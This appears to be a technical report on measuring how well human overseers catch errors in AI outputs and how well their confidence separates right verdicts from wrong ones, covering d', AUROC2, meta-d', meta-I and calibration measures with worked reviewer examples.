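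How well a doctor oversees a diagnostic tool depends on which cases each of them gets wrong, as well as on the doctor's own diagnostic skill. In the earlier hypothetical, the tool is right in 90% of cases and the doctor in 80%, so over 100 scans the tool makes 10 mistakes and the doctor, working alone, would make 20. Suppose the doctor rejects the tool's answer whenever they would have given the other answer.

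| Scans that both get wrong | Tool's wrong answers rejected (of 10) | Tool's right answers rejected (of 90) |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 10 | 20 |
| 2 | 8 | 18 |
| 10 | 0 | 10 |

The doctor is equally good at diagnosis in every row, but as an overseer ranges from catching every mistake to catching none and rejecting 10 good answers. The middle row is what to expect if the doctor and the tool make their mistakes independently. The doctor's d' as an overseer is then 1.68, the same as their d' as a diagnostician. It will be lower if the doctor and the tool find the same scans difficult. Testing how well overseers do the AI's job therefore can't replace testing how well they catch the AI's mistakes.

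In all three rows, 80% of the final answers are right, because the doctor has replaced the tool's answers with their own. An overseer can do better by leaning towards acceptance, as Berger and colleagues recommend when the AI is more accurate than the overseer. Suppose that half the scans are abnormal, that mistakes are independent and equally bad, and that the tool and the doctor are each as accurate on normal scans as on abnormal ones. The best criterion is then 1.31. With it, the doctor would overturn about 32% of the tool's wrong answers and 1.6% of its right ones, and almost 92% of the final answers would be right.

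The equivalence between judging an answer and producing one weakens when there are more than two possible answers. A doctor may be certain that a patient does not have appendicitis and have no idea what is wrong instead. In open-ended work, such as writing a sorting function, the equivalence disappears. An overseer who could not write the function may still notice that the AI's version returns the list in the wrong order, though rejecting that version does not supply a better one. An overseer who could write a good one may still miss a bug in the AI's code.

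Open-ended work creates a further difficulty for the two-party reading. An AI that writes a function or a legal brief isn't sorting anything into two classes, so it has a success rate but no d' in the usual sense, and the M-ratio has no denominator. The overseer still sorts the outputs into two classes, good and bad, so the overseer always has a d'.

### Good verdicts and well-placed doubt

Reviewer A from the earlier examples gives good verdicts, but suppose A's confidence is uninformative. A labels half of the verdicts "sure", and those are just as likely to be right as the rest. A new reviewer, D, understands only a quarter of the same 200 outputs. D judges those 50 (40 sound and 10 flawed) correctly and marks them "sure", then tosses a coin for each of the other 150 and marks them "unsure".

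| | Reviewer A | Reviewer D |
|---|---|---|
| Flawed outputs rejected (of 40) | 28 | 25 |
| Sound outputs rejected (of 160) | 16 | 60 |
| d' of the verdicts | 1.81 | 0.64 |
| "Sure" verdicts that were right | 86 of 100 | 50 of 50 |
| "Unsure" verdicts that were right | 86 of 100 | 75 of 150 |

On the two-party reading, Reviewer A is a better type 2 judge than D, because A's verdicts separate the AI's good work from its bad work much better. On the one-party reading, A's type 2 performance is at chance and D's is good. If a researcher wrote only that A had the higher "type 2 sensitivity", the claim would be true on the first reading and false on the second, and readers could not tell which was meant.

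Either reading could be useful to an employer. If the reviewer makes the final decision, the employer needs to know how well the verdicts separate flawed from sound outputs, and A is clearly better, with 28 mistakes to D's 75. Confidence matters when someone else can check the reviewer's decision. Dayan lists deciding whether to collect more information as one use of confidence, and passing a case to a colleague is one way to collect more.

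Suppose a senior reviewer who is never wrong rechecks every "unsure" verdict. For Reviewer A that means 100 rechecks, which correct 14 mistakes and leave 14. Rechecking a random 100 verdicts would have done just as well on average. For Reviewer D it means 150 rechecks, which correct all 75 mistakes. Each recheck of D's work corrects more than three times as many mistakes on average as a recheck of A's, but D makes so many more mistakes initially that the final results are better with D only if the senior reviewer has time for more than about 130 rechecks. Informative confidence makes rechecking more efficient, but only helps if someone is available to recheck.

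Reviewer D also exceeds the ceiling on type 2 performance, this time with one person in both roles. One way to score confidence is the probability that a random correct verdict received more of it than a random incorrect one, with ties counting half. D scores 0.70, while an ideal self-monitor with D's d' and criterion would score only 0.60 under the standard model. As Fleming and Lau state, that model assumes roughly constant difficulty, but D finds every output either easy or impossible. Dayan analyses the same mixture of certain knowledge and pure guesswork, and finds that its confidence carries more information than the standard model allows for the same error rate, because the rater knows where the errors come from. Real overseers are probably less extreme than D, but a lawyer who checks briefs in several areas of law may well know which areas they are weak in. The ceiling still holds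 for a reviewer who guesses on every output, because they have nothing to base their confidence on.

The rest of this report uses the one-party reading because it is more useful for oversight. Sensitivity (d') and criterion (c) describe the overseer's verdicts. Type 2 measures, including those with "metacognitive" in their names, describe the overseer's confidence in those verdicts. This convention separates the ability to catch errors from the ability to know when to ask for help, and it works for open-ended outputs as well as yes-or-no answers.

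### Which confidence to ask about

When asked "How confident are you?", overseers may report how sure the AI seems to be instead of how sure they are themselves. In *Beliefs about accuracy shape confidence attributions to humans and artificial agents* (2026), people estimated how confident an agent was in a visual task. They gave higher estimates when the agent responded faster and when the target was easier to see. Their estimates averaged 55 when the agent was right and 45 when it was wrong, so they partly tracked accuracy. But an overseer can think that an AI is very confident and still be sure that it is wrong.

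Even a question about the overseer's own verdict can be unclear if the two kinds of mistake are not equally serious. A pharmacist might stop a prescription that has only a 20% chance of containing a dosing error, because a missed error could kill someone and a second look takes five minutes. If a tester asks how confident the pharmacist is in that decision, the pharmacist could reasonably say 95%, because stopping the prescription was sensible, or 20%, because the dose is probably fine. Type 2 measures compare confidence with whether the verdict matched the reference label, so 20% is the relevant answer.

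It is safer to ask the overseer how likely the output is to be flawed. If the overseer rejected the output, the answer is the probability that the verdict is right. If the overseer accepted it, the tester subtracts the answer from 100% to get that probability. The tester can group the original answers by whether the outputs were flawed or sound to plot an ordinary ROC curve, then use the probabilities to measure how well the overseer's confidence separates right verdicts from wrong ones.

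## Measures of whether confidence separates right verdicts from wrong ones

An overseer's overconfidence is easy to calculate as average confidence minus average accuracy, but researchers have struggled to agree on one measure of how well confidence separates right judgements from wrong ones. *The confidence-noise confidence-boost (CNCB) model of confidence rating data* suggests this is one reason overconfidence has attracted much more interest. Rahnev (2025), in *A comprehensive assessment of current methods for measuring metacognition*, compares 17 measures, most of them variations on a few ideas.

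### Why the formula for d' does not carry over

Suppose an overseer marks each verdict "sure" or "unsure". The type 2 hit and false-alarm rates are then the shares of right and wrong verdicts marked "sure", and it is tempting to put them into the formula for d':

type 2 d' = z(type 2 hit rate) − z(type 2 false-alarm rate)

Type 2 d' depends partly on the overseer's general readiness to say "sure", so it isn't a pure measure of ability. Take an ideal observer with a d' of 2 and a criterion of 0, whose confidence depends only on how far the evidence lies from the criterion. If the observer says "sure" whenever that distance is more than 0.5, they will be sure of 82% of their right verdicts and 42% of their wrong ones, and the type 2 d' is 1.12. If they wait until the distance is more than 1.5, the shares fall to 37% and 4%, and the type 2 d' rises to 1.42, even though they are no better at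 knowing when they are right.

The formula fails because the function z requires complete bell curves. Right rejections come from the part of the flawed curve above the cut-off, and wrong rejections come from the part of the sound curve above it, so both distributions are bell curves with one side missing. The distribution of wrong rejections is highest at the cut-off and falls from there.

Barrett, Dienes and Seth (2013), in *Measures of Metacognition on Signal-Detection Theoretic Models*, calculated how large the error can be. For an ideal observer with a d' of 1, the type 2 d' could be 0.40 or 0.95 depending on where the observer placed the cut-offs for verdicts and confidence, even when all the rates were between 5% and 95%. With more extreme cut-offs, it could be negative or exceed the d' of the verdicts. When the verdict cut-off lay midway between the curves, the observer scored highest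 by reporting high confidence in almost none of the verdicts.

In 2001, Kunimoto, Miller and Pashler used this approach to build a measure called a', and studies that use it still turn up in literature searches. Rahnev leaves it out of the comparison because its distributional assumptions are wrong.

### Ranking verdicts by confidence

A type 2 ROC curve avoids the problem because it assumes nothing about the shape of the distributions. In an earlier example, Reviewer A's confidence was uninformative. Suppose instead that Reviewer A gives each of the same 200 verdicts high, medium or low confidence, with these results:

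| Confidence | Right verdicts (of 172) | Wrong verdicts (of 28) | Share right |
|---|---|---|---|
| High | 100 | 7 | 93% |
| Medium | 50 | 9 | 85% |
| Low | 22 | 12 | 65% |

The tester draws the curve as for graded verdicts. If only "high" counts as sure, the type 2 hit rate is 100 out of 172, or 58%, and the type 2 false-alarm rate is 7 out of 28, or 25%. If "medium" also counts as sure, the rates are 87% and 57%. Straight lines connect these two points to each other and to the bottom-left and top-right corners of the plot. The area under these lines, called the AUROC2, is 0.71. Reviewer D scored 0.70. A value of 0.5 means that confidence is uninformative, and 1 means that every right verdict received more confidence than every wrong one.

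Comparing each right verdict with each wrong one gives the same figure. There are 172 × 28 = 4,816 such pairs. Confidence is higher for the right verdict in 2,700 of them, lower in 702, and equal in 1,414. Counting each tie as half gives 3,407 out of 4,816, or 0.71.

AUROC2 depends only on the order of the confidence ratings. *Measuring (some aspects of) the metacognition of AI* (Servajean and Servajean, 2026) gives the example of someone who reports 100% confidence in every correct answer and 99% in every incorrect one. Their AUROC2 would be perfect, even though their overconfidence in the incorrect answers makes them poorly calibrated.

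Three older measures use the same counts. The Goodman–Kruskal gamma correlation excludes tied pairs and divides the difference between the other two groups of pairs by their total, which gives (2,700 − 702) / 3,402 = 0.59. Phi is the ordinary correlation between confidence and correctness, with a right verdict scored 1 and a wrong one 0. It is 0.29 if low, medium and high confidence are scored 1, 2 and 3. The confidence difference is the average confidence in right verdicts minus the average in wrong ones, here 2.45 − 1.82 = 0.63 points on that scale.

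Gamma has been the most popular of these measures. Barrett and colleagues cite a survey which found that half of 64 articles on metacognition from 2000 to 2008 used it. But gamma and phi both vary with a person's general readiness to say "sure". For the ideal observer with a d' of 2, moving the confidence cut-off from 0.5 to 1.5 raises gamma from 0.73 to 0.87 and lowers phi from 0.34 to 0.26. From the same data, a researcher using gamma could therefore conclude that the observer's self-knowledge had improved, and one using phi that it had declined, when it had not changed.

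Fleming and Lau recommend AUROC2 over gamma and phi because, in theory, an overseer's readiness to report high confidence does not affect it. This holds when the tester can see the whole curve. With few confidence grades, the straight lines joining the points cut off part of the area under the curve, and the amount depends on how the overseer uses the grades. Reviewer A's AUROC2 would have been 0.67 if they had merged "medium" with "low", and 0.65 if they had merged "medium" with "high". A tester who wants to compare overseers should give them all the same scale, with more than two grades.

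### Why AUROC2 favours overseers with an easy task

A more serious problem is that AUROC2 rises with the d' of the verdicts, even when observers use their evidence perfectly. On an easy task, most wrong verdicts come from borderline evidence, so they get low confidence. An ideal observer with a criterion of 0 and a very fine confidence scale scores 0.66 with a d' of 1, 0.80 with a d' of 2 and 0.90 with a d' of 3. An overseer with a d' of 3 who scored 0.80 would score higher than the ideal observer with a d' of 1, despite failing to use much of their evidence when rating confidence.

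AUROC2 also depends on the overseer's criterion. An overseer who accepts nearly everything is right almost only when the output is sound, so separating their right verdicts from their wrong ones is almost the same task as separating sound outputs from flawed ones. That is easier than judging one's own borderline decisions. With a d' of 2, the ideal AUROC2 rises from 0.80 at a criterion of 0 towards 0.92 as the criterion becomes extreme. Barrett and colleagues likewise find that the best attainable AUROC2 is largest when the observer gives the same response on almost every trial, and conclude that it cannot directly measure metacognition. A reviewer who hardly ever rejects anything could therefore look unusually self-aware.

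Servajean and Servajean raise the point about d' for language models, which researchers often compare on AUROC2 alone. They asked three models from 2025 to answer yes-or-no questions and rate their confidence. In one task, the models decided whether someone had deleted the word "the" from a sentence, which is close to what an AI overseer does. GPT-5's d' on this task was more than twice that of either DeepSeek-V3.2-Exp or Mistral-Medium-2508. Because of this, its confidence would have separated right answers from wrong ones better even if all three models had been equally good at using what they knew. Servajean and Servajean still found that GPT-5 did better after adjusting for d', but they judged the difference too uncertain to establish that it mattered in practice.

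### Meta-d' and the M-ratio

Meta-d' is the usual way to allow for d'. Maniscalco and Lau start from the fact that, in the standard model, an observer's d' and criterion completely determine the type 2 ROC curves that an ideal self-monitor would produce. The calculation can therefore run backwards, from the observed confidence ratings to the d' that would have produced them. The steps are:

1. Calculate d' and c from the accept/reject verdicts alone, ignoring confidence.
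2. Divide c by d' to get the relative criterion. For Reviewer A it is 0.38 / 1.81 = 0.21.
3. Choose a trial value of d' and multiply it by the relative criterion to place the verdict cut-off.
4. Place confidence cut-offs on both sides of the verdict cut-off. With three grades there are two on each side.
5. Calculate how often the model predicts each grade for right and wrong rejections, and for right and wrong acceptances.
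6. Adjust the trial d' and the confidence cut-offs until the predictions make the observed ratings as likely as possible. The best-fitting trial value is meta-d'.
7. Divide meta-d' by the d' from the first step to get the M-ratio.

The procedure holds the relative criterion fixed because the same c would fall at a different place relative to the curves at each trial value of d'. With a d' of 3, the flawed curve peaks at 1.5, so a cut-off of 1 lies below the peak. With a d' of 1, the curve peaks at 0.5, so the same cut-off lies well above the peak. Keeping the relative criterion at one-third moves the cut-off to 0.33, which is in a similar place between the curves as before.

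Suppose a reviewer has a d' of 2 and a criterion of 0, and is sure of 65% of their right verdicts and 30% of their wrong ones, with the same percentages for acceptances and rejections. For each value of d' tried in the search, the tester can set the model's confidence cut-offs so that 30% of wrong verdicts count as sure, as they do for the reviewer, and then calculate the share of right verdicts that count as sure.

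| Trial d' | Right verdicts marked "sure" when 30% of wrong ones are |
|---|---|
| 0.5 | 42% |
| 1.0 | 54% |
| 1.5 | 65% |
| 2.0 | 75% |

The trial value of 1.5 matches the reviewer's results, so meta-d' is 1.5 and the M-ratio is 0.75. If the reviewer's confidence had reflected all the evidence behind their verdicts, they would have been sure of 75% of their right verdicts at the same type 2 false-alarm rate. Real data with several grades rarely fit any trial value exactly, so the sixth step is to find the most likely one.

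Reviewer A's table of 172 right and 28 wrong verdicts is not enough to calculate meta-d', because fitting it requires separate confidence ratings for acceptances and rejections. Pooling them can be badly misleading. Suppose an overseer with a d' of 1 and a criterion of 0.5 checks equal numbers of flawed and sound outputs, and is sure of every acceptance but sure of a rejection only when the evidence is overwhelming. They would be sure of 64% of their right verdicts and 76% of their wrong ones, so their confidence would appear worse than useless. Meta-d' would still be 1, because the model allows a stricter confidence cut-off for rejections than for acceptances.

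Researchers can also fit meta-d' separately to acceptances and rejections. Overseers' confidence in acceptances is especially important because a flawed output gets through only if someone accepts it. But Barrett and colleagues found the separate values less stable than a combined one, and oversight data can contain very few errors of each kind. Reviewer A wrongly accepted 12 outputs, and Reviewer B wrongly rejected only 4.

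### What the ratio means

An M-ratio of 1 means confidence separates right verdicts from wrong ones as well as the standard model allows, given the d' of the verdicts. A ratio of 0.7 means confidence ratings reflect 70% of the sensitivity behind the verdicts. Fleming and Lau describe the other 30% as evidence lost between making the decision and judging it.

Maniscalco and Lau simulated such a loss over ten million decisions with a d' of 2, adding random noise to the evidence before using it to set confidence. The noise left the verdicts as good as before but lowered meta-d' to 1.07, for an M-ratio of just over a half. They call meta-d' "descriptive but not explanatory", because other processes could have produced the same ratings. For example, Fleming and Lau note that people whose confidence cut-offs shift from one decision to the next would also have a lower ratio. An employer who finds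 a ratio of 0.5 therefore doesn't know whether the reviewer has a poor sense of their own certainty or uses the rating scale inconsistently, which may be much easier to fix.

A ratio above 1 means that confidence contains information that the verdict did not use. *HMeta-d* (Fleming, 2017) lists hunches, further thought about the evidence and knowledge of other influences on performance as possible sources of this information. If a programmer accepts some code, runs a test and then rates their confidence, their ratio could easily exceed 1. Reviewer D's ratio could also exceed 1, because they found every output either easy or impossible. In a test of overseers, high ratios are as likely to result from items of uneven difficulty as from exceptional self-knowledge.

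Two overseers can have the same meta-d' but different M-ratios. Maniscalco and Lau imagine one observer with a d' of 1 and another with a d' of 2, both with a meta-d' of 1. Their confidence separates right decisions from wrong ones equally well, but the first observer uses all the available evidence and the second uses half. A manager deciding how much to rely on confidence when choosing what to recheck would care mainly about meta-d'. The M-ratio is more relevant to training, because it shows whether the overseer has knowledge that isn't reflected in their confidence.

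The ratio becomes unstable when d' is small, which is a concern in oversight. The people in Berger and colleagues' datasets, for example, had a d' of 0.43. An error of 0.3 in meta-d' would change their ratio by 0.7, compared with 0.17 for Reviewer A. Some researchers subtract d' from meta-d' instead of dividing by it, and others take the logarithm of the ratio, which reduces the influence of extreme values on group averages.

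Meta-d' also becomes unstable when any of its underlying rates is close to 0 or 100%, for the same reason that d' does. Barrett and colleagues tried two exclusion rules, the stricter of which drops anyone with a rate below 5% or above 95%. That rule would exclude Reviewer B, who rejected 2.5% of sound outputs. In a study of professional overseers, it could remove the most careful people.

The same normalisation works with other measures. Rahnev calculates the AUROC2, gamma, phi and confidence difference expected of an ideal observer with the person's d' and criterion, then takes the ratio of the observed value to the expected one, or the difference between them. The ratio for AUROC2 can mislead because uninformative confidence gives an AUROC2 of 0.5, not 0. If the expected value is 0.80, an overseer whose confidence is uninformative still gets a ratio of 0.63, which could be mistaken for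 a respectable M-ratio.

### Estimating the ratio for a group

A standard meta-d' fit needs many ratings from each person and gives a single estimate with no measure of its uncertainty. If a person never gave high confidence to a wrong rejection, the software usually adds a small amount to every count to avoid a zero, which can bias the estimate when there are few verdicts. Researchers often compare groups as if every person's estimate were equally precise.

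Fleming's HMeta-d addresses these problems with a hierarchical Bayesian model, which treats each person's M-ratio as a draw from a distribution for the whole group and estimates the individuals and the group together. People with few or inconsistent ratings have less influence on the group estimate, and their own estimates move towards the average. Researchers don't need to pad zero counts. The model gives a range of plausible values for the group's M-ratio, with a probability for each, so researchers can see whether the data support a difference between two groups, support no difference or are inconclusive.

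The method starts from a prior, which specifies how plausible different ratios are before seeing the data. Fleming based it on 167 estimates from laboratory studies of perception and made it somewhat wider than the spread of those estimates. It is not known whether radiologists or code reviewers fall in the same range, but users can change the prior, and it has little effect when there is enough data.

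HMeta-d suits comparisons between groups, such as trained and untrained overseers. It is less suited to certifying one person, because an unusually good or bad overseer with few ratings will appear closer to average than they are. By default, it treats each person's d' as known and estimates only the M-ratio, but it has an option to estimate both together. Joint estimation seems preferable for overseers who have seen few flawed outputs, because their d' is uncertain.

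### Measuring confidence in bits

Dayan proposes a measure that does not assume bell curves. It is called meta-I, and it is the mutual information between correctness and confidence: how much learning someone's confidence reduces uncertainty about whether they were right. The unit is the bit, the uncertainty of a fair coin toss. If p is the share of right decisions, the uncertainty before seeing any confidence rating is

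h(p) = −p log₂ p − (1 − p) log₂(1 − p)

The uncertainty about whether a decision is right, h, is 1 bit when half the decisions are right and 0 when all or none are. To find meta-I, the tester calculates h separately for each confidence grade, averages these values weighted by how often the person used each grade, and subtracts that average from the h for all decisions together.

In Dayan's example, a person judged which way a striped pattern tilted and was right in 855 of 998 decisions. This accuracy leaves 0.593 bits of uncertainty about whether a given decision was right.

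| Confidence | Decisions | Right | Uncertainty that remains (bits) |
|---|---|---|---|
| High | 420 | 415 | 0.093 |
| Low | 578 | 440 | 0.793 |

The weighted average of the last column is about 0.499 bits, so confidence removed 0.094 bits, or 16% of the uncertainty. (The paper prints one of the fractions as 440/548, but the denominator should be 578, and the published result is correct.)

For Reviewer A, the uncertainty is 0.584 bits, and the three grades remove 0.057 bits, or about 10% of it. Merging "medium" with "low" would reduce the amount removed to 0.039 bits. Dayan considers it an advantage that meta-I rewards finer distinctions, because someone who can tell an 82% chance of being right from an 88% chance knows more than someone who can only say "80 to 90%". The M-ratio normally gives an ideal observer no credit for the finer scale.

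The advantage comes with an upward bias in small samples, because chance alone makes some grades look more accurate than others. With 200 verdicts and three grades, a reviewer whose confidence was unrelated to accuracy would still score about 0.007 bits on average, and more grades would raise that figure. Testers should compare the score with those they get after randomly shuffling the confidence ratings across verdicts.

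Meta-I also depends on the person's accuracy, and Dayan offers two ways to correct for this. One divides meta-I by the value for an ideal observer with the same d', much as the M-ratio does. The other divides by the original uncertainty, which is how the percentages above were calculated. The ideal observer's meta-I rises with d' at first but falls at high levels, because someone who is almost always right has little uncertainty for their confidence to remove.

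Mutual information ignores the direction of the relationship, so a reviewer who was sure mainly when wrong could have the same meta-I as one who was sure mainly when right. If Reviewer A's "high" and "low" labels were swapped, meta-I would still be 0.057 bits, but AUROC2 would drop from 0.71 to 0.29. The reversed ratings would be just as useful to someone who knew about the swap, but they would mislead anyone who didn't, so a tester who reports meta-I should also report the share of right verdicts at each grade.

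Fitousi (2025), in *Information-Theoretic Measures of Metacognitive Efficiency*, extends the approach to tasks with more than two responses, where meta-d' does not apply. This could matter for overseers who can accept an output, reject it or send it back for changes. Fitousi also proposes measures of how much the distribution of confidence differs between right and wrong answers, and tests them on people who matched photographs of faces.

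### Modelling where confidence goes wrong

Meta-d' and meta-I describe how informative confidence is but not how people produce it. Process models describe that process and measure the size of the error in it, so a lower number is better.

Meta-noise comes from a model in which the verdict cut-off is steady but the confidence cut-offs shift from one decision to the next. As *Type-1 and type-2 decisions feature computational noise of similar magnitude* explains, the model assumes that the shifts follow a lognormal distribution, which is skewed and has only positive values. The cut-off for a confident rejection can therefore move closer to the verdict cut-off or further away, but can't cross to the acceptance side. A reviewer with high meta-noise might reject two similar outputs but be sure of the first rejection and unsure of the second.

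Meta-uncertainty comes from a model by Boundy-Singer, Ziemba and Goris, in *Confidence reflects a noisy decision reliability estimate*. In their account, confidence depends on the distance from the verdict cut-off and on how much the person trusts the evidence:

confidence = distance of the evidence from the verdict cut-off / estimated spread of the evidence

Suppose the evidence about each of two pieces of code lies 1 unit above a programmer's cut-off. The programmer's impressions have a spread of 0.5 for the first piece, which is in a familiar language, and 2 for the second, which is in an unfamiliar one. Confidence should be the distance from the cut-off divided by the spread, which gives 2 for the first piece and 0.5 for the second. Meta-uncertainty is how much the programmer's estimate of the spread varies from one output to the next. In the model, this estimate is right on average and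 follows a lognormal distribution.

This seems to describe oversight better than a model with one fixed level of difficulty, because overseers find some outputs harder to read than others. In one dataset, 19 people judged tilted patterns at different contrasts, and the version that divided distance by the spread fitted every person better than a version that used distance alone.

Boundy-Singer and colleagues add that their model measures how well people separate reliable decisions from unreliable ones, which is not quite the same as separating right from wrong. A reliable decision is one that the person would make again. The difference matters when overseers consistently miss some kinds of error. A lawyer who never notices invented statistics accepts them every time, so the lawyer's confidence could predict very well whether the lawyer would accept them again and still be a terrible guide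 to whether the brief is sound.

Fleming and Lau describe another process model, in which people draw one sample of evidence for the decision and a second, partly related sample for their confidence. The model can separate noise in the evidence from shifting cut-offs, but they consider its results harder to interpret than meta-d'.

Process models are useful only if people produce their confidence in the way the models assume. Their estimates should also broadly agree with the descriptive measures. *Reverse engineering of metacognition* reports a close inverse relationship between its estimate of metacognitive noise and the M-ratio in simulations, but a weaker one in real data (a correlation of −0.48). Meta-d' also makes strong assumptions. Arnold, Johnston and colleagues call it "questionable" to assume that repeated exposure to the same input produces normally distributed experiences. This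 assumption is harder to defend for overseers, because they seldom see the same output twice and the normal distribution therefore has to cover differences between outputs too.

### What each measure needs and assumes

All of these measures need reference labels and a confidence rating for every verdict. The table lists what else they require.

| Measure | What else the tester needs | What it assumes |
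|---|---|---|
| Type 2 d' | One division of the ratings into high and low | Normally distributed evidence for right and wrong verdicts, which contradicts the standard model |
| Phi and the confidence difference | Numerical scores for the grades | That steps between grades are equal; comparisons also require similar accuracy and similar use of the scale |
| Gamma | Grades in order | No particular curve shape; comparisons require similar accuracy and similar use of the scale |
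| AUROC2 | Grades in order, preferably more than two | No particular curve shape; comparisons require similar d' and c |
| Meta-d' and M-ratio | Ratings for each combination of verdict and label; d' well above 0 for the ratio | Two kinds of output, two verdicts, equal-width bell curves and roughly constant difficulty |
| HMeta-d | The same counts from a group of overseers | The assumptions of meta-d', a prior, and overseers similar enough to inform one another's estimates |
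| Meta-I | Enough verdicts at each grade | No particular curve shape or order of grades; comparisons require the same number of grades |
| Meta-noise | Ratings for each combination of verdict and label, and software to fit the model | Normally distributed evidence, a steady verdict cut-off and confidence cut-offs that vary lognormally |
| Meta-uncertainty | Many verdicts, preferably at several levels of difficulty, and software to fit the model | Normally distributed evidence and confidence that depends on a lognormally varying estimate of its spread |

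## Calibration and why it cannot stand in for discrimination

Forecasters call the ability to separate right verdicts from wrong ones discrimination. An overseer can be more confident in every right verdict than in any wrong one and still give percentages that are badly off. Calibration concerns the percentages themselves, which AUROC2 and the M-ratio ignore. An overseer is well calibrated if 70% of the verdicts they give 70% confidence turn out to be right, 90% of those they give 90%, and so on for every figure they use.

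### Overconfidence, underconfidence and averages that hide both

The simplest check of calibration compares a reviewer's average confidence with the share of their verdicts that were right. Reviewer A is right 86% of the time, so an average confidence of 96% would be 10 points overconfident, and an average of 76% would be 10 points underconfident.

Lane (2025), in *A comprehensive review of classifier probability calibration metrics*, calls it crude to compare average confidence with overall accuracy, because opposite errors can cancel. Suppose Reviewer A states 99% confidence in half of the verdicts and 73% in the other half, and 86% of each half are right. A's average confidence matches the overall accuracy of 86%, but A is overconfident by 13 points when stating 99% and underconfident by 13 points when stating 73%. A calibration curve, which plots the share of verdicts that are right against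 the stated confidence, shows both errors. Points below the diagonal indicate overconfidence, and points above it indicate underconfidence.

Calibration errors on acceptances and rejections can also cancel out. If Reviewer A states 86% confidence in every verdict, A is perfectly calibrated over all 200 verdicts. But only 28 of A's 44 rejections are right (64%), compared with 144 of 156 acceptances (92%), so 86% is too high for rejections and too low for acceptances. Testers should therefore draw separate calibration curves for acceptances and rejections.

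### Expected calibration error

The most widely used measure of miscalibration is the expected calibration error (ECE). The tester sorts verdicts into groups with similar confidence, usually bins of equal width, and calculates

ECE = sum over groups of (share of verdicts in the group × |average confidence − share right|)

The vertical bars mean the tester ignores the sign of each gap, so overconfidence in one bin can't cancel underconfidence in another. For the reviewer who says 99% or 73%, the ECE is 13 points if the two figures fall into separate bins. If one wide bin holds both, the ECE is 0.

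Noise, by contrast, raises the ECE. *V-ECE* (2026) explains that the estimate is positive even for a perfectly calibrated source, because the share correct in each bin varies by chance. If a perfectly calibrated overseer spread 200 verdicts evenly over ten confidence levels between 50% and 100%, chance alone would produce an ECE of about 7 points. Using more bins increases the noise because each bin contains fewer verdicts.

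Chatterjee and Barber (2026), in *A Ranking Approach for Measuring Calibration*, show that no method can guarantee an accurate estimate of calibration without assumptions about how the share of correct judgements varies with confidence. Their own method avoids bins by sorting the judgements by stated probability and comparing each one's error with its neighbour's. Binning is also harder with human overseers, because they tend to round to multiples of 5 or 10, which may fall exactly on the edge of a bin. *Miscalibrated AI improves human calibration* (2026) calculated the result once with such answers in the lower bin and once with them in the upper bin, then averaged the two. If there are enough judgements at each stated probability, testers can instead treat each probability as its own group.

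### The Brier score and its three parts

The Brier score, which meteorologists developed for weather forecasts, is the average squared error of the stated probabilities:

Brier score = average of (stated probability − outcome)²

The outcome is 1 if the verdict was right and 0 if it was wrong. A lower score is better. At 90% confidence, a right verdict adds 0.01 to the total before averaging, and a wrong one adds 0.81.

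Take all the verdicts with a stated confidence p, and let q be the share of them that were right. Their average squared error is

q(1 − p)² + (1 − q)p² = (p − q)² + q(1 − q)

Only the term (p − q)² depends on what the overseer states, and it is smallest when p equals q. Overseers therefore get the best expected score by stating the probability they believe. Statisticians call a score with this property strictly proper.

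In 1973 the meteorologist Allan Murphy split the score into three parts. If a is the share right over all verdicts, averaging the equation above over the groups gives

Brier score = reliability − resolution + uncertainty

- reliability = average of (p − q)²
- resolution = average of (q − a)²
- uncertainty = a(1 − a)

Reliability is the calibration error, so a lower value is better, despite the name. Fleming and Lau also list "reliability" among the names psychologists use for discrimination. Resolution is the term that reflects discrimination. It is high when the verdicts at some confidence grades are nearly all right and many of those at other grades are wrong, and it is 0 when every grade has the same share of right verdicts. Uncertainty depends only on how often the overseer is right.

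Resolution depends on how often the overseer is right at each confidence level, not on the percentages she assigns to those levels. Fleming and Lau give the example of someone who is right 60% of the time and states 90% confidence in every right answer and 80% in every wrong one. They suggest that more widely spaced ratings would increase her resolution. But by their formula, her resolution is already at its maximum of 0.24, because all her answers at one level are right and all those at the other are wrong. Wider spacing could improve only her calibration.

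Resolution also differs from AUROC2 because it ignores direction. *Discrimination, Calibration, and Ranking* (2026) points out that a source whose predictions are always the exact opposite of the truth has maximal resolution. An overseer who was surest when wrong could likewise have high resolution but an AUROC2 near 0. The split also becomes meaningless if every verdict has a different percentage, because each group then contains a single verdict, which is either right or wrong. Lane notes that this is less of a problem with human forecasters, who reuse round figures.

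### Two cases that separate the properties

An overseer can be well calibrated without discriminating between right and wrong verdicts, or discriminate without being well calibrated. Reviewer A's uniform 86% confidence is perfectly calibrated over all verdicts, but every comparison between a right and a wrong verdict is a tie, so AUROC2 is 0.5. If we apply the earlier example from Servajean and Servajean to the same 200 verdicts, the reviewer reports 100% confidence in the 172 right ones and 99% in the 28 wrong ones, so discrimination is perfect but calibration is poor.

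Most real overseers fall between these extremes. Reviewer E also gets 172 of 200 verdicts right. E states 86% confidence in 100 verdicts, of which 96 are right, and 66% confidence in the other 100, of which 76 are right. The last column shows E's results after a tester relabels 86% as 96% and 66% as 76%.

| | Always 86% | 100% if right, 99% if wrong | Reviewer E | Reviewer E, relabelled |
|---|---|---|---|---|
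| Average confidence | 86% | 99.9% | 76% | 86% |
| ECE (points) | 0 | 13.9 | 10 | 0 |
| AUROC2 | 0.5 | 1 | 0.71 | 0.71 |
| Reliability | 0 | 0.137 | 0.010 | 0 |
| Resolution | 0 | 0.120 | 0.010 | 0.010 |
| Uncertainty | 0.120 | 0.120 | 0.120 | 0.120 |
| Brier score | 0.120 | 0.137 | 0.120 | 0.110 |

Calibration and discrimination are not fully independent. According to *More on verification of probability forecasts for football outcomes* (2021), a perfectly calibrated forecast with no discrimination must be constant and equal to the overall rate. An overseer whose confidence varies but is uninformative, like the one who said 99% or 73%, must therefore be miscalibrated at some confidence level.

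### Repairing calibration afterwards

Relabelling improved Reviewer E's calibration without changing AUROC2, because AUROC2 depends only on the order of the grades. Any relabelling that keeps the grades in the same order and does not merge them leaves AUROC2 unchanged. A common method raises the stated odds to a fixed power and, if necessary, multiplies them by a constant. With a power of one half, 99% (odds of 99 to 1) becomes 91% (about 10 to 1), and 90% (9 to 1) becomes 75% (3 to 1).

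*Miscalibrated AI improves human calibration* used this method on an image classifier that was 94% accurate but gave overly cautious probabilities. The method lowered the classifier's reliability term from 0.036 to 0.005 without changing its accuracy. Li and Steyvers (2025) point out in *Beyond Accuracy: How AI Metacognitive Sensitivity improves AI-assisted Decision Making* that developers can often fix an AI system's calibration afterwards, but improving its discrimination typically requires changing its design or training.

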